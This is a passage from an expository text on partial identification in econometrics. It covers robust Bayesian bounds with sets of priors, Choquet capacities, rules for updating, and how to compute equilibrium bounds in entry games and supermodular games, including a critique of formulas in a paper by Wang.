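| Lowest posterior probability | 0.25 for a share of at most 0.55 | ν |
| Range of posterior means | 0.40 to 0.60 | Lower and upper average |

A conditional prior that puts all its weight on one point for each φ corresponds to a selection rule that never randomises. Giacomini and Kitagawa observe that also allowing conditional priors that spread their weight does not widen the bounds on the probability of any closed set. With their theorem, they also answer a question that Wasserman left open in 1990, about which sets of priors guarantee that the lower posterior probability is a belief function.

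Identified sets in statistics are often intervals, but the prediction sets of the entry game contain one or two separate outcomes. A closer match comes from structural vector autoregressions, which macroeconomists use to model how shocks, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates, move several economic variables over time. Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa (2024), in *SVARs with breaks*, study versions in which the economy changes at certain dates and the identified set can consist of a few isolated points. They note that non-Bayesians usually pick one of these points and proceed as if it were the only one. Standard Bayesian algorithms can also miss some points. Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa compute all of them, just as an analyst can list all the equilibria of a game.

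### How much of an answer comes from the prior

A pollster who settles on one conditional prior gets a single answer. If r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 at each φ, the posterior probability that the population share is at most 0.55 is

0.25(1) + 0.5(0.75) + 0.25(0.35) = 0.71.

Without that assumption about r, the pollster can say only that the probability is at least 0.25.

Giacomini and Kitagawa propose a measure of how much a single prior contributes. It compares the width of an ordinary credible interval, which has a chosen probability such as 90 per cent under the single posterior, with the width of a robust one, which has at least that probability under every posterior in the set. In the survey, the shortest ordinary interval centred on 0.50 runs from 0.36 to 0.64. The robust interval runs from 0.32 to 0.68 because it has to contain all three identified sets. If it left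 out part of one, some posterior could put a quarter of its weight outside. The widths are 0.28 and 0.36, so the choice of prior shortened the interval by 22 per cent.

The difference persists however much data the pollster collects. Suppose the true φ is 0.5 and the sample grows without limit. The ordinary interval approaches 0.41 to 0.59, which lies strictly inside the identified set of 0.40 to 0.60. The pollster would be 90 per cent sure of a range that excludes values the data can never rule out. The robust interval approaches the identified set. The lower probability of a share of at most 0.55 falls from 0.25 to 0, because it came entirely from the chance that φ was 0.4.

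Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, under continuity and other regularity conditions, the range of posterior means converges to the true identified set if that set is convex. If the set consists of isolated points, the range includes the values between them as well. Convergence can fail when an assumption concerns particular observations, for example that a certain shock was positive in a certain month. *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions* (2021) explains that in such models the admissible values depend on the data as well as on φ, so the range of posterior means no longer estimates the identified set. The range still shows which conclusions hold under every unrevised prior.

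The unrevised prior can matter a great deal. In their study of monetary policy, Giacomini and Kitagawa found that assumptions about the signs of responses did little to narrow the identified sets, so the standard Bayesian results came largely from the prior. All the 90 per cent robust regions they report contain zero. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) notes that robust methods have revealed the same problem in several other applications. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, use a similar set of priors to guard a central bank's choice of interest rates against the worst case.

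### Opinions between one prior and all of them

There is a reasonable case for keeping a single prior. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) defends an analysis in which the data locate the identified region and the prior determines how probability is distributed within it, because this uses whatever the analyst knows. For example, a pollster who reached some non-respondents after earlier surveys knows something about them.

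Admitting every conditional prior discards this knowledge, because it gives certainty that every non-respondent would vote no the same standing as any other belief. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, argue that a single prior and the set of all conditional priors both often represent a researcher's knowledge poorly, and propose sets of priors between these two extremes.

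*Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (Liao 2024) describes another intermediate approach, in which the analyst states how badly an assumption is likely to fail but takes no position on anything else. In the survey, the assumption might be that non-respondents resemble respondents, so that r = φ. Suppose the pollster thinks this is exactly right with probability 0.5 and wrong by 0.2 with probability 0.5, but has no idea in which direction. An error of 0.2 in r moves the population share by 0.04, so the posterior mean lies between 0.48 and 0.52.

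The random-set formulas still apply. For each φ and each size of error, the share has one or two possible values, like the equilibria of a town in the entry game. But the narrow range depends on the pollster's view of the likely error, and adding respondents won't correct that view if it is wrong. Liao therefore treats the choice as part of the model.

### Contaminated priors

The pollster may also have doubts about the prior for φ. A common way to express them is to trust a base prior P with weight 1 − ε and to allow anything at all with the remaining weight ε. The ε-contaminated set contains every prior of the form

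(1 − ε)P + εR,

where R is any distribution. Peter Huber and Volker Strassen studied capacities for robust statistics in 1973, and this set is one of the field's standard examples.

For any event other than the empty set and the whole space, Caprio and colleagues give the lower probability as (1 − ε)P(A) and the upper probability as (1 − ε)P(A) + ε. The lower probability is a belief function. Its masses are (1 − ε) times the base probability on each single value, plus a mass of ε on the whole space. A game would have the same capacity if a fraction ε of towns allowed every outcome and each of the other towns had exactly one equilibrium. The Choquet integral simplifies to

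∫ f dν = (1 − ε)(average of f under P) + ε(smallest value of f).

If the base prior assigns probability 1/3 to each of φ = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and ε is 0.1, the prior mean of φ lies between 0.49 and 0.51.

These doubts fade as data arrive, unlike doubts about r. Before the survey, the probability that φ is 0.5 lies between 0.30 and 0.40. After 17 of 34 respondents say yes, applying Bayes' rule to every prior in the set gives a range from 0.46 to 0.57. If 170 of 340 had said yes, both ends of the range would be above 0.99.

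The data have this effect because every prior in the set gives each value of φ a probability of at least 0.30. If the pollster admitted every possible prior for φ, the set would include one that gives 0.4 probability 1 and another that gives 0.6 probability 1, and no survey would change either. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, make the general point that someone who starts from complete ignorance learns nothing by updating each prior, however strong the data. This is a good reason to use a single prior for φ, as Giacomini and Kitagawa do. They give other reasons, including that this prior's influence disappears in large samples.

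### Bayes' rule for a capacity

With contaminated priors, one can find the worst case by trying each place where the free weight could go. For more complicated sets, one would like to compute the posterior bounds from the prior capacity alone. Wasserman and Kadane (1990), in *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities*, bound the posterior probability of an event A by a formula with two Choquet integrals. Let L be the likelihood, let L_A equal L on A and 0 elsewhere, and let L_B be the same for the complement B of A. Then

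highest posterior probability of A ≤ ∫ L_A dν* / ( ∫ L_A dν* + ∫ L_B dν ).

For the contaminated prior and the event φ = 0.5, only the relative likelihoods matter, which are 1, 2 and 1 for the three values of φ. The first integral is 2 × 0.40 = 0.80 and the second is 1 × 0.60 = 0.60. The bound is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.60) = 0.57, which is the true maximum.

The bound is exact whenever ν is 2-monotone and the set of priors is its whole core. The posterior probability of A rises with the average of L_A and falls with the average of L_B, so the worst case would be a single prior that maximizes the first average and minimizes the second. The core contains such a prior because L_A and −L_B are comonotone. Both functions are at least as large anywhere in A as anywhere in B, L_A is constant on B, and L_B is constant on A.

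Wasserman and Kadane also prove a converse. If the set of priors is compact and meets a further closure condition, the bound is exact for every event and likelihood only if ν is 2-monotone. Caprio and colleagues extend the formula to uncertain likelihoods and show that the updated lower probability is again 2-monotone.

### Sets of priors that are not cores

Many natural sets of priors do not satisfy these conditions. Suppose the pollster will say only that no value of φ is more than twice as likely as another. The priors consistent with this are the ones we get by giving each value a weight between 1 and 2 and then rescaling the weights. DeRobertis and Hartigan studied such sets in *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures*. These sets are convenient because they keep their form under Bayes' rule, which multiplies both limits on each weight by the likelihood.

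In this set, the lowest probability of any one value is 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.20, and the lowest probability of any two is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.50. These numbers form a 2-monotone capacity, but its core is larger than the set. For example, the core contains the distribution with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, which is outside the set because one value is two and a half times as likely as another.

The Choquet integral therefore gives a range that is too wide. It puts the lowest mean of φ at 0.47, but the lowest mean under any prior in the set is 0.475. The formula for the posterior also gives too high an upper bound. If the first two respondents both say yes, the highest posterior probability of φ = 0.5 is 0.49, but the formula gives 0.51.

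The differences are small here, and the wider range is still valid. To get the exact range, an analyst has to optimise over the set of priors directly. The same is true if the set contains all priors within a given distance of a benchmark, or if the contamination R must have a single peak. Giacomini and colleagues warn that it is often not easy to check whether the Choquet formula applies.

### Three ways to condition on an event

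Wasserman and Kadane's formula starts from a capacity but gives the same result as updating each prior separately. Other rules update the capacity itself and can give different results. *On using random relations to generate upper and lower probabilities* states that there is no single concept of upper or lower conditional probability.

Take the entry game again, with pure equilibria only, and suppose an analyst learns that firm 1 has entered. How likely is it that firm 2 has entered as well? Gong and Meng compare three rules that one could use:

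- The generalised Bayes rule conditions every distribution in the core and reports the range. Both firms enter with probability 0.09, and firm 1 enters with a probability between 0.40 and 0.65.
- Dempster's rule removes from each prediction set the outcomes that the news excludes, drops the sets that become empty, and rescales the remaining masses. The pair {(1,0), (0,1)} becomes {(1,0)}, so its mass of 0.25 counts towards firm 1 entering alone.
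- The geometric rule keeps only the prediction sets in which firm 1 enters in every equilibrium, and drops the pair altogether.

| Rule | Probability that firm 2 has also entered |
|---|---|
| Generalised Bayes | 0.138 to 0.225 |
| Dempster | 0.138 |
| Geometric | 0.225 |

The generalised Bayes rule is the right one for the equilibrium problem because it allows for every selection rule. The other two rules replace ignorance about selection with a definite assumption. Dempster's answer is correct if firm 1 wins every contested town, and the geometric answer is correct if firm 2 does. *Comparing Three Ways to Update Choquet Beliefs* (2009) also finds that, for a bet with two results, only the generalised Bayes rule treats the good and the bad result symmetrically.

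The generalised Bayes rule can, however, widen the range of probabilities for an event whatever the evidence turns out to be, an effect known as dilation. Gong and Meng discuss a puzzle in which the world's greatest boxer fights the greatest wrestler while someone tosses a fair coin. Nobody has any idea who will win. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won, without saying which. Before the report, the probability of heads was one half. Afterwards it equals the probability that the boxer wins, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the witness had instead reported that neither combination occurred, the probability of heads would equal the wrestler's chance of winning, which is just as uncertain.

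The three rules agree when the probability of the news does not depend on selection. Suppose the analyst learns that exactly one firm has entered, which has probability 0.87 under every selection rule. No prediction set mixes outcomes that fit the news with outcomes that do not, so all three rules put the probability that the entrant is firm 1 between 0.31/0.87 = 0.36 and 0.56/0.87 = 0.64.

Giacomini and Kitagawa's method has this property too. The probability of the survey results depends on φ but not on r, so it is the same under every conditional prior. Updating each prior separately gives the same bounds as keeping the identified sets and changing only their masses, so the pollster does not have to choose between rules for conditioning.

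### An opinion is not a selection rule

The masses in the two problems have different meanings. In the entry game, they are frequencies of towns. The survey concerns one population with one true φ, and the mass of 0.25 is how strongly the pollster believes that φ is 0.4. Surveying more respondents would move the posterior towards a single identified set, but studying more towns would not make the towns' costs more alike.

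Wang draws on Giacomini and Kitagawa's work to analyse games, but notes that the source of uncertainty differs. A selection rule is a fact about how firms behave, and data on outcomes can partly reveal it. For example, firm 1's entry into 60 per cent of markets implied that it won four fifths of the contested ones.

The respondents' answers can never do this for the pollster's conditional prior. Visiting some of the non-respondents would give the pollster new data whose likelihood depends on r, and this would shrink the identified set. The firms' record leaves every prediction set unchanged and only shows how often each equilibrium occurs.

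The extreme cases also differ in how believable they are. It is easy to imagine a region where the older firm always gets the contested towns, and the lower or upper average would then be an accurate forecast. The corresponding conditional prior requires certainty, before asking any non-respondents, that all of them would vote no. Few people hold such an opinion, so a pollster can reasonably exclude it from the set of priors. Excluding the prior does not rule out the value it implies. If φ is 0.5, the true population share could still be 0.40.

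## When the bounds can be computed without simulation

The lower average is the expected value of f at the worst equilibrium of each game. This suggests a general way to compute it:

1. Draw a value of u from its distribution.
2. Find every equilibrium of the resulting game.
3. Record the smallest and the largest value of f among them.
4. Repeat many times, then average the smallest values and the largest values separately.

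Ciliberto and Tamer applied this kind of simulation to entry games in their 2009 study of US airlines. For each pattern of entry, they counted how often it was the only equilibrium and how often it was one of several.

In the running example, the planner's welfare at the worst equilibrium has a mean of 2.81 across towns and a standard deviation of 1.25. With 10,000 draws, the standard error of the simulated lower average is 1.25/100, or about 0.0125, so the simulation will usually come within 0.025 of the true value. The width of the range, 0.5, has a standard error of about 0.009 if the analyst uses the same draws for both ends, and twice that with separate draws.

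So sampling error is a minor problem here. The second step takes most of the computation, because the analyst has to find all the equilibria for every draw, and repeat the search for every policy that changes the payoffs. Mistakes in this step also do more harm than sampling error. If the search misses the worst equilibrium, the recorded minimum is too high and the range is too narrow, and more draws will not correct it.

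### Finding every equilibrium

With m potential entrants there are 2^m outcomes. To test whether an outcome is an equilibrium, the analyst checks whether any of the m firms would gain by switching. That makes 10,240 checks per draw with ten firms and about 21 million with twenty. At 10,000 draws, twenty firms need about 210 billion checks for each policy. There can also be many equilibria. If ten identical firms face a market with room for exactly five, any five of them can enter, which gives 252 pure equilibria. Mixed equilibria are harder to find, because the analyst has to solve equations for the probabilities.

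The number of events grows even faster. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2013) count the inequalities for the airline study in *Inference on Causal and Structural Parameters Using Many Moment Inequalities*. The study had six potential entrants: four major airlines and two groups of smaller ones. Six entrants can form 64 patterns of entry, and bounding the probability of each pattern from below and above takes 128 inequalities. Sharp bounds on the model's parameters would require around 2^64 inequalities, or 18 billion billion, about one for each event. Bounding the average of a single f requires the capacities of at most 63 events.

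Kline and Tamer reduce the computation by separating payoffs from policies. For a given solution concept, a game's equilibria depend only on its payoffs, so they compute the smallest and largest values of the outcome of interest once for each point on a grid of possible payoffs. For each set of parameters, they then draw payoffs, look up the stored values and average them. All the computations for their airline application took less than an hour on a mid-range consumer processor and graphics card.

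A grid suits games with few payoffs. An entry game with two firms needs only four dimensions, because each firm has one profit if it enters alone and another if its rival also enters. But if there are ten firms and each firm's profit depends on exactly which others enter, there are 10 × 2^9 = 5,120 payoffs, which is too many for a grid.

### Correlated equilibrium as a shortcut

Another way to avoid the search is to replace Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium, the mediator-based concept that Kline and Tamer favour. The problem then becomes a linear programme (minimising or maximising a weighted sum subject to linear inequalities), which standard software solves quickly.

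The unknowns are the probabilities q(y) of the outcomes. Take a contested town where c₁ is 0.55 and c₂ is 0.7. Firm 1 would earn 0.25 alone and lose 0.25 beside firm 2. Firm 2 would earn 0.1 alone and lose 0.4 beside firm 1. The analyst minimises average welfare, Σ q(y) f(y), over all probabilities that satisfy four conditions:

- Firm 1 obeys when told to enter: 0.25 q(1,0) ≥ 0.25 q(1,1).
- Firm 2 obeys when told to enter: 0.1 q(0,1) ≥ 0.4 q(1,1).
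- Firm 1 obeys when told to stay out: 0.25 q(0,1) ≥ 0.25 q(0,0).
- Firm 2 obeys when told to stay out: 0.4 q(1,0) ≥ 0.1 q(0,0).

The minimum is 1.33, which the mediator reaches by choosing (0,0) and (0,1) with probability 4/9 each and (1,0) with probability 1/9. The worst Nash equilibrium in this town is the mixed one, where average welfare is 1.70, and the worst pure equilibrium gives 2. The programme's range always contains the range for Nash equilibria, and here it is wider.

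For ten firms the programme has 1,024 unknowns and 20 conditions of this kind, so it is still small. But the analyst has to solve it for every draw of u, so the shortcut removes the search for equilibria but still requires simulation.

### Regions with known probabilities

Simulation is unnecessary when the analyst can divide the values of u into a few regions, each with a single prediction set, and calculate each region's probability. These probabilities determine the masses, which determine both averages. The cost table of the entry game divides the values of u this way. Kline and Tamer note that economists commonly split the two-firm game into five regions according to its equilibria.

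The formulas for the masses are short. Let pᵢ be the probability that firm i's cost is below its revenue beside a rival, and qᵢ the probability that its cost is below its revenue alone. If the costs are independent, then

m({(1,1)}) = p₁p₂,

m({(0,0)}) = (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂),

m({(1,0)}) = p₁(1 − p₂) + (q₁ − p₁)(1 − q₂),

m({(1,0), (0,1)}) = (q₁ − p₁)(q₂ − p₂),

and swapping the firms in the third line gives m({(0,1)}). With uniform costs, p is 0.3 and q is 0.8 for both firms, which gives the masses used so far.

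The formulas work for any distribution of independent costs. Suppose each firm's cost is normal with mean 0.55 and standard deviation 0.25. The two revenues, 0.3 and 0.8, are one standard deviation below and above the mean, so p is 0.159 and q is 0.841. The mass of the contested towns rises from 0.25 to 0.47, and average welfare lies between 2.51 and 3.44. If the two costs are correlated, their probabilities can no longer be multiplied, but numerical routines can compute the probability of a rectangle under a bivariate normal distribution to many digits without random draws.

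The same formulas give the bounds under a new policy, without a new search. With uniform costs, a payment of 0.1 to each entrant raises p to 0.4 and q to 0.9. The range of average welfare, before subtracting the cost of the payments, then moves from 2.81–3.31 to 3.04–3.54.

The method becomes impractical as the number of firms grows. With m similar firms, revenue can take m values depending on how many enter, which divides each firm's range of possible costs into m + 1 bands. The table for two firms has nine cells, and a table for ten firms would have 11^10, or about 26 billion.

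### Least and greatest equilibria

Games with strategic complements allow a different shortcut. In these games, a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the others. Suppose the two firms in the running example are shops that bring each other customers. Revenue is now 0.3 for a shop that enters alone and 0.8 for each shop if both enter. Costs are uniform as before.

| | c₂ below 0.3 | c₂ from 0.3 to 0.8 | c₂ above 0.8 |
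|---|---|---|---|
| **c₁ below 0.3** | (1,1): 0.09 | (1,1): 0.15 | (1,0): 0.06 |
| **c₁ from 0.3 to 0.8** | (1,1): 0.15 | (0,0) or (1,1): 0.25 | (0,0): 0.10 |
| **c₁ above 0.8** | (0,1): 0.06 | (0,0): 0.10 | (0,0): 0.04 |

One outcome is higher than another if at least one player's action is higher in it and no player's action is lower. Of the two equilibria in the central square, (1,1) is higher than (0,0). In the original game, neither of the equilibria (1,0) and (0,1) is higher than the other.

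A game with complements always has a lowest and a highest equilibrium. Let B(y) be the outcome in which every player best responds to the others' actions in y. (Ties between actions have probability zero when costs are continuous.) Because the players' actions are complements, a higher y gives a B(y) that is at least as high. An equilibrium is an outcome with B(y) = y. In 1955 Alfred Tarski proved that any such increasing map has a least and a greatest fixed point, provided every collection of outcomes has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. In 1990 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts applied this result to supermodular games, the standard class of games with complements.

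Wang finds these two equilibria with an algorithm that Donald Topkis published in 1979. It starts with nobody entering and applies B repeatedly. The first round can only move players up, so, because B is increasing, every later round can only move them up too, and the process must stop. It stops at an equilibrium, since B no longer changes anything. This is the least equilibrium because the process can never rise above any equilibrium e. The starting point is no higher than e, so the outcome after one round is no higher than B(e), which equals e, and the same holds after every later round. Starting with everyone entering and moving down leads to the greatest equilibrium.

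With twenty firms this takes at most 21 rounds of 20 checks, or 420 checks for each end, instead of 21 million.

If f never falls when a player's action rises, its smallest value is at the least equilibrium and its largest is at the greatest. The planner's welfare of 0, 2, 4 or 5 has this property. For the two shops, the lower average is

5(0.39) + 4(0.06) + 2(0.06) + 0(0.24 + 0.25) = 2.31,

and the upper average is higher by 5(0.25), which makes it 3.56.

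The bounds on the two shops' entry probabilities now also add up to the bounds on the expected number of entrants. Each shop enters with a probability between 0.45 and 0.70, and the expected number of entrants lies between 0.90 and 1.40. In the original game, the sums gave 0.80 to 1.30, but the true value was 1.05. The bounds add up here because the same equilibrium has the lowest action for both shops in every town.

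Each part has to rise with the actions, though. The earlier split of welfare into 4 if shop 1 enters, plus 2 if shop 2 enters, minus 1 if both do, doesn't meet this condition. The last part falls when a second shop enters, so its lowest value comes from the greatest equilibrium. Adding the bounds of the three parts therefore gives 2.06 to 3.81 instead of 2.31 to 3.56, even though welfare as a whole rises with every action.

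### Wang's theorem for players with private information

With many players whose payoffs are common knowledge, the analyst still has to draw u and run the iteration for every draw. Wang avoids this by assuming that each player sees only their own shock. Player i gains

αᵢ − εᵢ + (sum of βᵢⱼ over the other players j who act)

from acting and 0 from not acting. The direct payoff αᵢ and the spillovers βᵢⱼ are public, and the private shocks εᵢ are independent draws from a known distribution F. Players cannot react to shocks they do not see, so they respond to one another's probabilities of acting. An equilibrium is a list of probabilities σ that satisfies

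σᵢ = F(αᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼ σⱼ) for every player i.

When no βᵢⱼ is negative, the actions are complements and the right-hand side rises with every σⱼ. Tarski's theorem therefore applies to lists of probabilities as it did to lists of actions.

In Wang's Theorem 3.1, the average probability of acting is lowest when the selection rule always picks the least equilibrium and highest when it always picks the greatest. The lower bound on the sum of the players' probabilities also equals the sum of their individual lower bounds, and the same holds for the upper bounds. This is because each player's probability in any equilibrium lies between that player's probabilities in the least and greatest equilibria. Mixing equilibria cannot take it outside those limits, and each of the two rules reaches its limit for all players at once. The same reasoning applies to any function f that increases with every player's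 action, because with independent shocks the expected value of f increases with each player's probability.

In Remark 3.1, Wang identifies the two bounds with Choquet integrals with respect to a capacity on the set of equilibria and its conjugate. The analyst knows everything that is common knowledge among the players, so there is only one game. The capacity is therefore 1 on the full set of equilibria and 0 on every proper subset, and the Choquet integral of welfare with respect to it is welfare at the worst equilibrium.

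A symmetric example shows the calculation. Two neighbouring shops decide whether to open on Sundays. Opening costs 3, brings in 6 if the other shop opens too, and carries a private shock with the standard logistic distribution. If each shop expects the other to open with probability σ, equilibrium requires

σ = 1/(1 + exp(3 − 6σ)).

Starting from 0 and from 1 and feeding each result back into the right-hand side gives the following values.

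| Round | From 0 | From 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.047 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.062 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.933 |
| 4 | 0.069 | 0.931 |
| Limit | 0.071 | 0.929 |

There is also an equilibrium at σ = 0.5, but the analyst doesn't need to find it. The expected number of open shops lies between 0.14 and 1.86, twice the bounds for one shop.

The method saves more computation in larger games. Wang cites a result that games with complements tend to have many equilibria. Ten separate streets, each with two such shops, have 3^10 = 59,049 equilibria, but the same two iterations still find the smallest and largest. This makes the method practical for Wang's application, which covers a whole village of households.

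### What "closed form" means here

Wang describes the result as a closed-form expression that one can solve "without numerical error". The closed form gives the average once the equilibrium probabilities are known, but those probabilities come from iteration because the Sunday equation has no solution in terms of elementary functions.

Computing the bounds directly avoids sampling error. In the Sunday game, the remaining error falls by about 60 per cent in each round near the end, and after 12 rounds it is below one millionth. A simulation would need about 66 billion draws to estimate a probability of 0.071 with a standard error of one millionth. Stopping early makes the range slightly too wide, never too narrow, because values that start from 0 never rise above the least equilibrium and values that start from 1 never fall below the greatest.

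Even if the calculation is correct, a small error in the payoffs can make the lower bound badly wrong. If the cost of opening falls from 3 to 2.59, the least equilibrium rises from 0.07 to 0.19. At 2.58 the low equilibrium no longer exists, and the least equilibrium jumps to 0.96. An estimate of the cost from data could be off by far more than 0.01. The iteration also needs dozens of rounds when the cost is near this jump.

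### Outcome functions that fall with some actions

Suppose the town wants to know the probability that exactly one shop opens on a Sunday. This is 2σ(1 − σ) in an equilibrium with probability σ, which gives 0.13 at both the least and the greatest equilibrium but 0.50 at the middle one. An analyst who ran only the two iterations would conclude that the probability was exactly 0.13, when it could be anything from 0.13 to 0.50.

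A capacity on outcomes does not solve this problem, because the range it gives, 0.01 to 0.62, is too wide. That range comes from taking the worst and best of the three equilibria separately for each pair of shocks, which lets the choice of equilibrium depend on both shocks even though neither shop sees the other's. This makes no difference for functions that rise with every action, since the least equilibrium is worst whatever the shocks are.

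Wang's Corollary 3.1 has a related problem. It concerns a second measure of welfare, the players' average payoff excluding their private shocks. In the Sunday game, this payoff is −3σ + 6σ² per shop. It equals −0.18, 0 and 2.39 at the three equilibria, so the true range is from −0.18 to 2.39.

The corollary gives −2.76 as the lower end. Its proof minimises the two terms separately. The cost term, −3σ, is lowest at the greatest equilibrium, and the spillover term, 6σ², is lowest at the least one, so the formula combines the two:

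−3(0.929) + 6(0.071)² = −2.76.

No selection rule can produce this value. The bound is valid, but it isn't sharp when some direct payoffs are negative. A planner willing to accept a loss of 1 per shop would wrongly conclude that the loss might be larger.

The upper end has a different fault. Wang's first version, from October 2024, prints the same direct-payoff term at both ends, although the proof derives that term only for the lower end. The November version repeats the error. The printed formula still gives the correct upper end of 2.39 in the Sunday game, but it fails when direct payoffs are positive. Suppose opening has a direct payoff of 1 instead of −3, and the shocks are centred on 4 instead of 0. The shops behave as before, but welfare without the shocks is now σ + 6σ², which is 6.11 at the greatest equilibrium. The printed upper end is 0.071 + 6(0.929)² = 5.25, so the printed range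 excludes welfare at this equilibrium.

When no direct payoff is negative, evaluating the whole expression at the least and greatest equilibria gives the right range. When some direct payoffs are negative, one can either find every equilibrium and evaluate welfare at each, or include the shocks in welfare. Wang leaves the shocks out, citing work by William Brock and Steven Durlauf, because they would make the model "analytically intractable". But the ends of the range are still easy to find with the shocks included, because the least equilibrium is the worst for every player and the greatest is the best. In a higher equilibrium the other players act more often, which never hurts anyone when the spillovers are nonnegative. Each player could also keep their old rule for when to act, so their best reply must do at least as well.

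With logistic shocks, a shop's full expected payoff is ln(1 + exp(−3 + 6σ)). This is 0.07 at the least equilibrium, 0.69 at the middle one and 2.65 at the greatest, so the sharp range is 0.07 to 2.65.

### Strategic substitutes

The original entry game has substitutes, and the iteration does not converge in a contested town. If both firms start outside the market, both want to enter, and once both are in, both want to leave. The process alternates forever between (0,0) and (1,1), neither of which is an equilibrium. All the equilibria lie between these two outcomes, but a range from 0 to 2 entrants is of little use when every pure equilibrium has exactly one.

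With two firms, one can avoid this problem by ranking firm 2's actions in reverse, so that staying out counts as the higher action. Entry by firm 1 then makes firm 2's higher action more attractive, and the game has complements. The least equilibrium in a contested town is (0,1) and the greatest is (1,0), which gives the correct range of 0.40 to 0.65 for the probability that firm 1 enters. The method does not work for the number of entrants, because that number falls when firm 2 takes its new higher action.

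This device does not work for three competing firms. Reversing one firm's actions makes it a complement of the other two but leaves those two as substitutes, and no other choice of reversals does better. Wang also warns that finding the least and most favourable selection rules is much more complicated when equilibria are unranked. For such games the analyst usually has to return to regions or simulation.

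### Complete information

In section 7.1 of the paper, Wang lets players see everyone's shocks instead of only their own. The least equilibrium still has the lowest action for every player, and the bounds still add up. But the probability that a player acts no longer solves an equation. Its lower bound is the probability of drawing shocks for which the player acts in every equilibrium, which Wang calls "hard to compute".

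Wang suggests searching over the choices of each player's neighbours. It seems simpler to draw the shocks, iterate once from nobody acting and once from everybody acting, and average the results over draws. Each draw gives both ends of the range for every player. This reintroduces sampling error but still avoids searching for every equilibrium.

Predicted probabilities can also depend on whether information is private or complete. In the Sunday game the difference is small. Each shop opens with a probability between 0.090 and 0.910 if the shops see each other's shocks, and between 0.071 and 0.929 if they do not. The difference is much larger in the game where two shops bring each other customers. With public costs, each shop enters with a probability between 0.45 and 0.70. With private costs, a shop enters if its cost is below 0.3 + 0.5σ, so the entry probability σ satisfies σ = 0.3 + 0.5σ,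 and the only solution is 0.60.

Private information is a plausible assumption for households in a village who cannot know everyone else's circumstances. It is less plausible for two shops that have traded on the same street for years. Assuming it there to simplify computation would replace a range of 0.45 to 0.70 with a single number that the facts do not support.

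## Bounds for games estimated from data

Economists rarely know firms' revenues in advance. They have to infer them from the outcomes they observe, and the capacity limits what they can infer. Let P(A) be the fraction of a very large number of towns in which the outcome lies in A. If the model is correct, P must lie in the core of ν, which means that

P(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A.

These are Artstein's inequalities, and the model implies nothing else about P.

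In the entry game, suppose both firms enter in 9 per cent of towns and neither enters in 4 per cent, as the model predicts. For each firm, entering alone is the only equilibrium in 31 per cent of towns, so each must enter alone in at least that share. If firm 1 enters alone in 50 per cent of towns and firm 2 in 37 per cent, the model fits, with firm 1 as the entrant in 76 per cent of the contested towns. If the shares are instead 60 and 27 per cent, firm 2's share is too low for any selection rule to explain, so the analyst must be wrong about the revenues, the distribution of costs or the way firms play.

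### Payoffs that fit the data

Perhaps the firms earn different amounts beside a rival. Call these shared revenues r₁ and r₂, and keep the revenue of 0.8 for a firm alone and the uniform costs. Both firms enter when each one's cost is below its shared revenue, so r₁r₂ must equal 0.09. The earlier formulas for the masses then give

ν({(1,0)}) = 0.8r₁ + 0.07 and ν({(0,1)}) = 0.8r₂ + 0.07.

With observed frequencies of 0.50 and 0.37, r₁ can be at most 0.5375 and r₂ at most 0.375. Since r₂ = 0.09/r₁, r₁ must also be at least 0.24. The identified set is therefore all pairs (r₁, 0.09/r₁) with r₁ between 0.24 and 0.5375. The data cannot distinguish the low end of this range, where firm 1 earns little beside its rival but wins every contested town, from the high end, where it earns a lot beside its rival but wins none.

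Galichon and Henry define the identified set as the parameter values for which some selection rule reproduces the data. They prove that these are the values for which P lies in the core, so a finite list of inequalities determines the set when there are finitely many outcomes. In Jovanovic's game, where both firms entered in 16 per cent of markets, the only inequality that matters is 0.16 ≤ θ², so θ can be anything from 0.4 to 1.

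The frequency of 0.60 that ruled out equal revenues of 0.3 is compatible with unequal revenues, but only if r₁ is between 0.36 and 0.66.

Data from a different kind of town might shrink the identified set, although more towns of the same kind would not. Suppose every revenue is higher by 0.1 in larger towns, so that both firms enter there with probability (r₁ + 0.1)(r₂ + 0.1). If that probability were exactly 0.16, then r₁ + r₂ would be 0.6, and since r₁r₂ = 0.09, both revenues would have to be 0.3. This would be hard to establish in practice, because the probability varies only from 0.160 to 0.170 over the whole identified set, and an estimate from 1,000 larger towns has a standard error of 0.012.

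### Which events to check

With n outcomes there are 2^n − 2 inequalities, one for each event except the empty event and the event that contains every outcome. The entry game has 14, but the four for single outcomes and the one for "exactly one firm enters" are enough, because the other nine follow by addition. For example, the frequency with which firm 1 enters must be at least 0.31 + 0.09 = 0.40, which equals the capacity of that event. The two are equal because (1,0) and (1,1) are never both equilibria in the same town, so the sum covers every prediction set inside the event.

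Galichon and Henry call a sufficient collection of events core-determining and show how to find small collections of this kind in games with certain monotone structures. Leaving out an event that is not redundant makes the test too weak. If an analyst dropped "exactly one firm enters" from the five events, frequencies of 0.31 for each firm entering alone, 0.04 for neither and 0.34 for both would pass, although both firms can enter in only 9 per cent of towns.

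If there is no small collection of events to check, one can find the event that fits worst by minimising ν*(A) − P(A) over all events. The model fits if and only if the minimum is 0, which is the value at the empty event. When all equilibria are pure, this difference is a submodular function of A (it satisfies the 2-monotone inequality with the sign reversed), and standard algorithms can minimise such functions without checking every event.

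### From a set of payoffs to a range of predictions

An analyst who wants to predict the effect of a policy faces two sources of uncertainty, because many payoffs fit the data and each gives a range of outcomes. The table gives the probability that firm 1 enters under the earlier subsidy of 0.1 to each entrant, for revenues that fit the frequency of 0.50.

| r₁ | r₂ | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
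| 0.24 | 0.375 | 0.396 | 0.634 |
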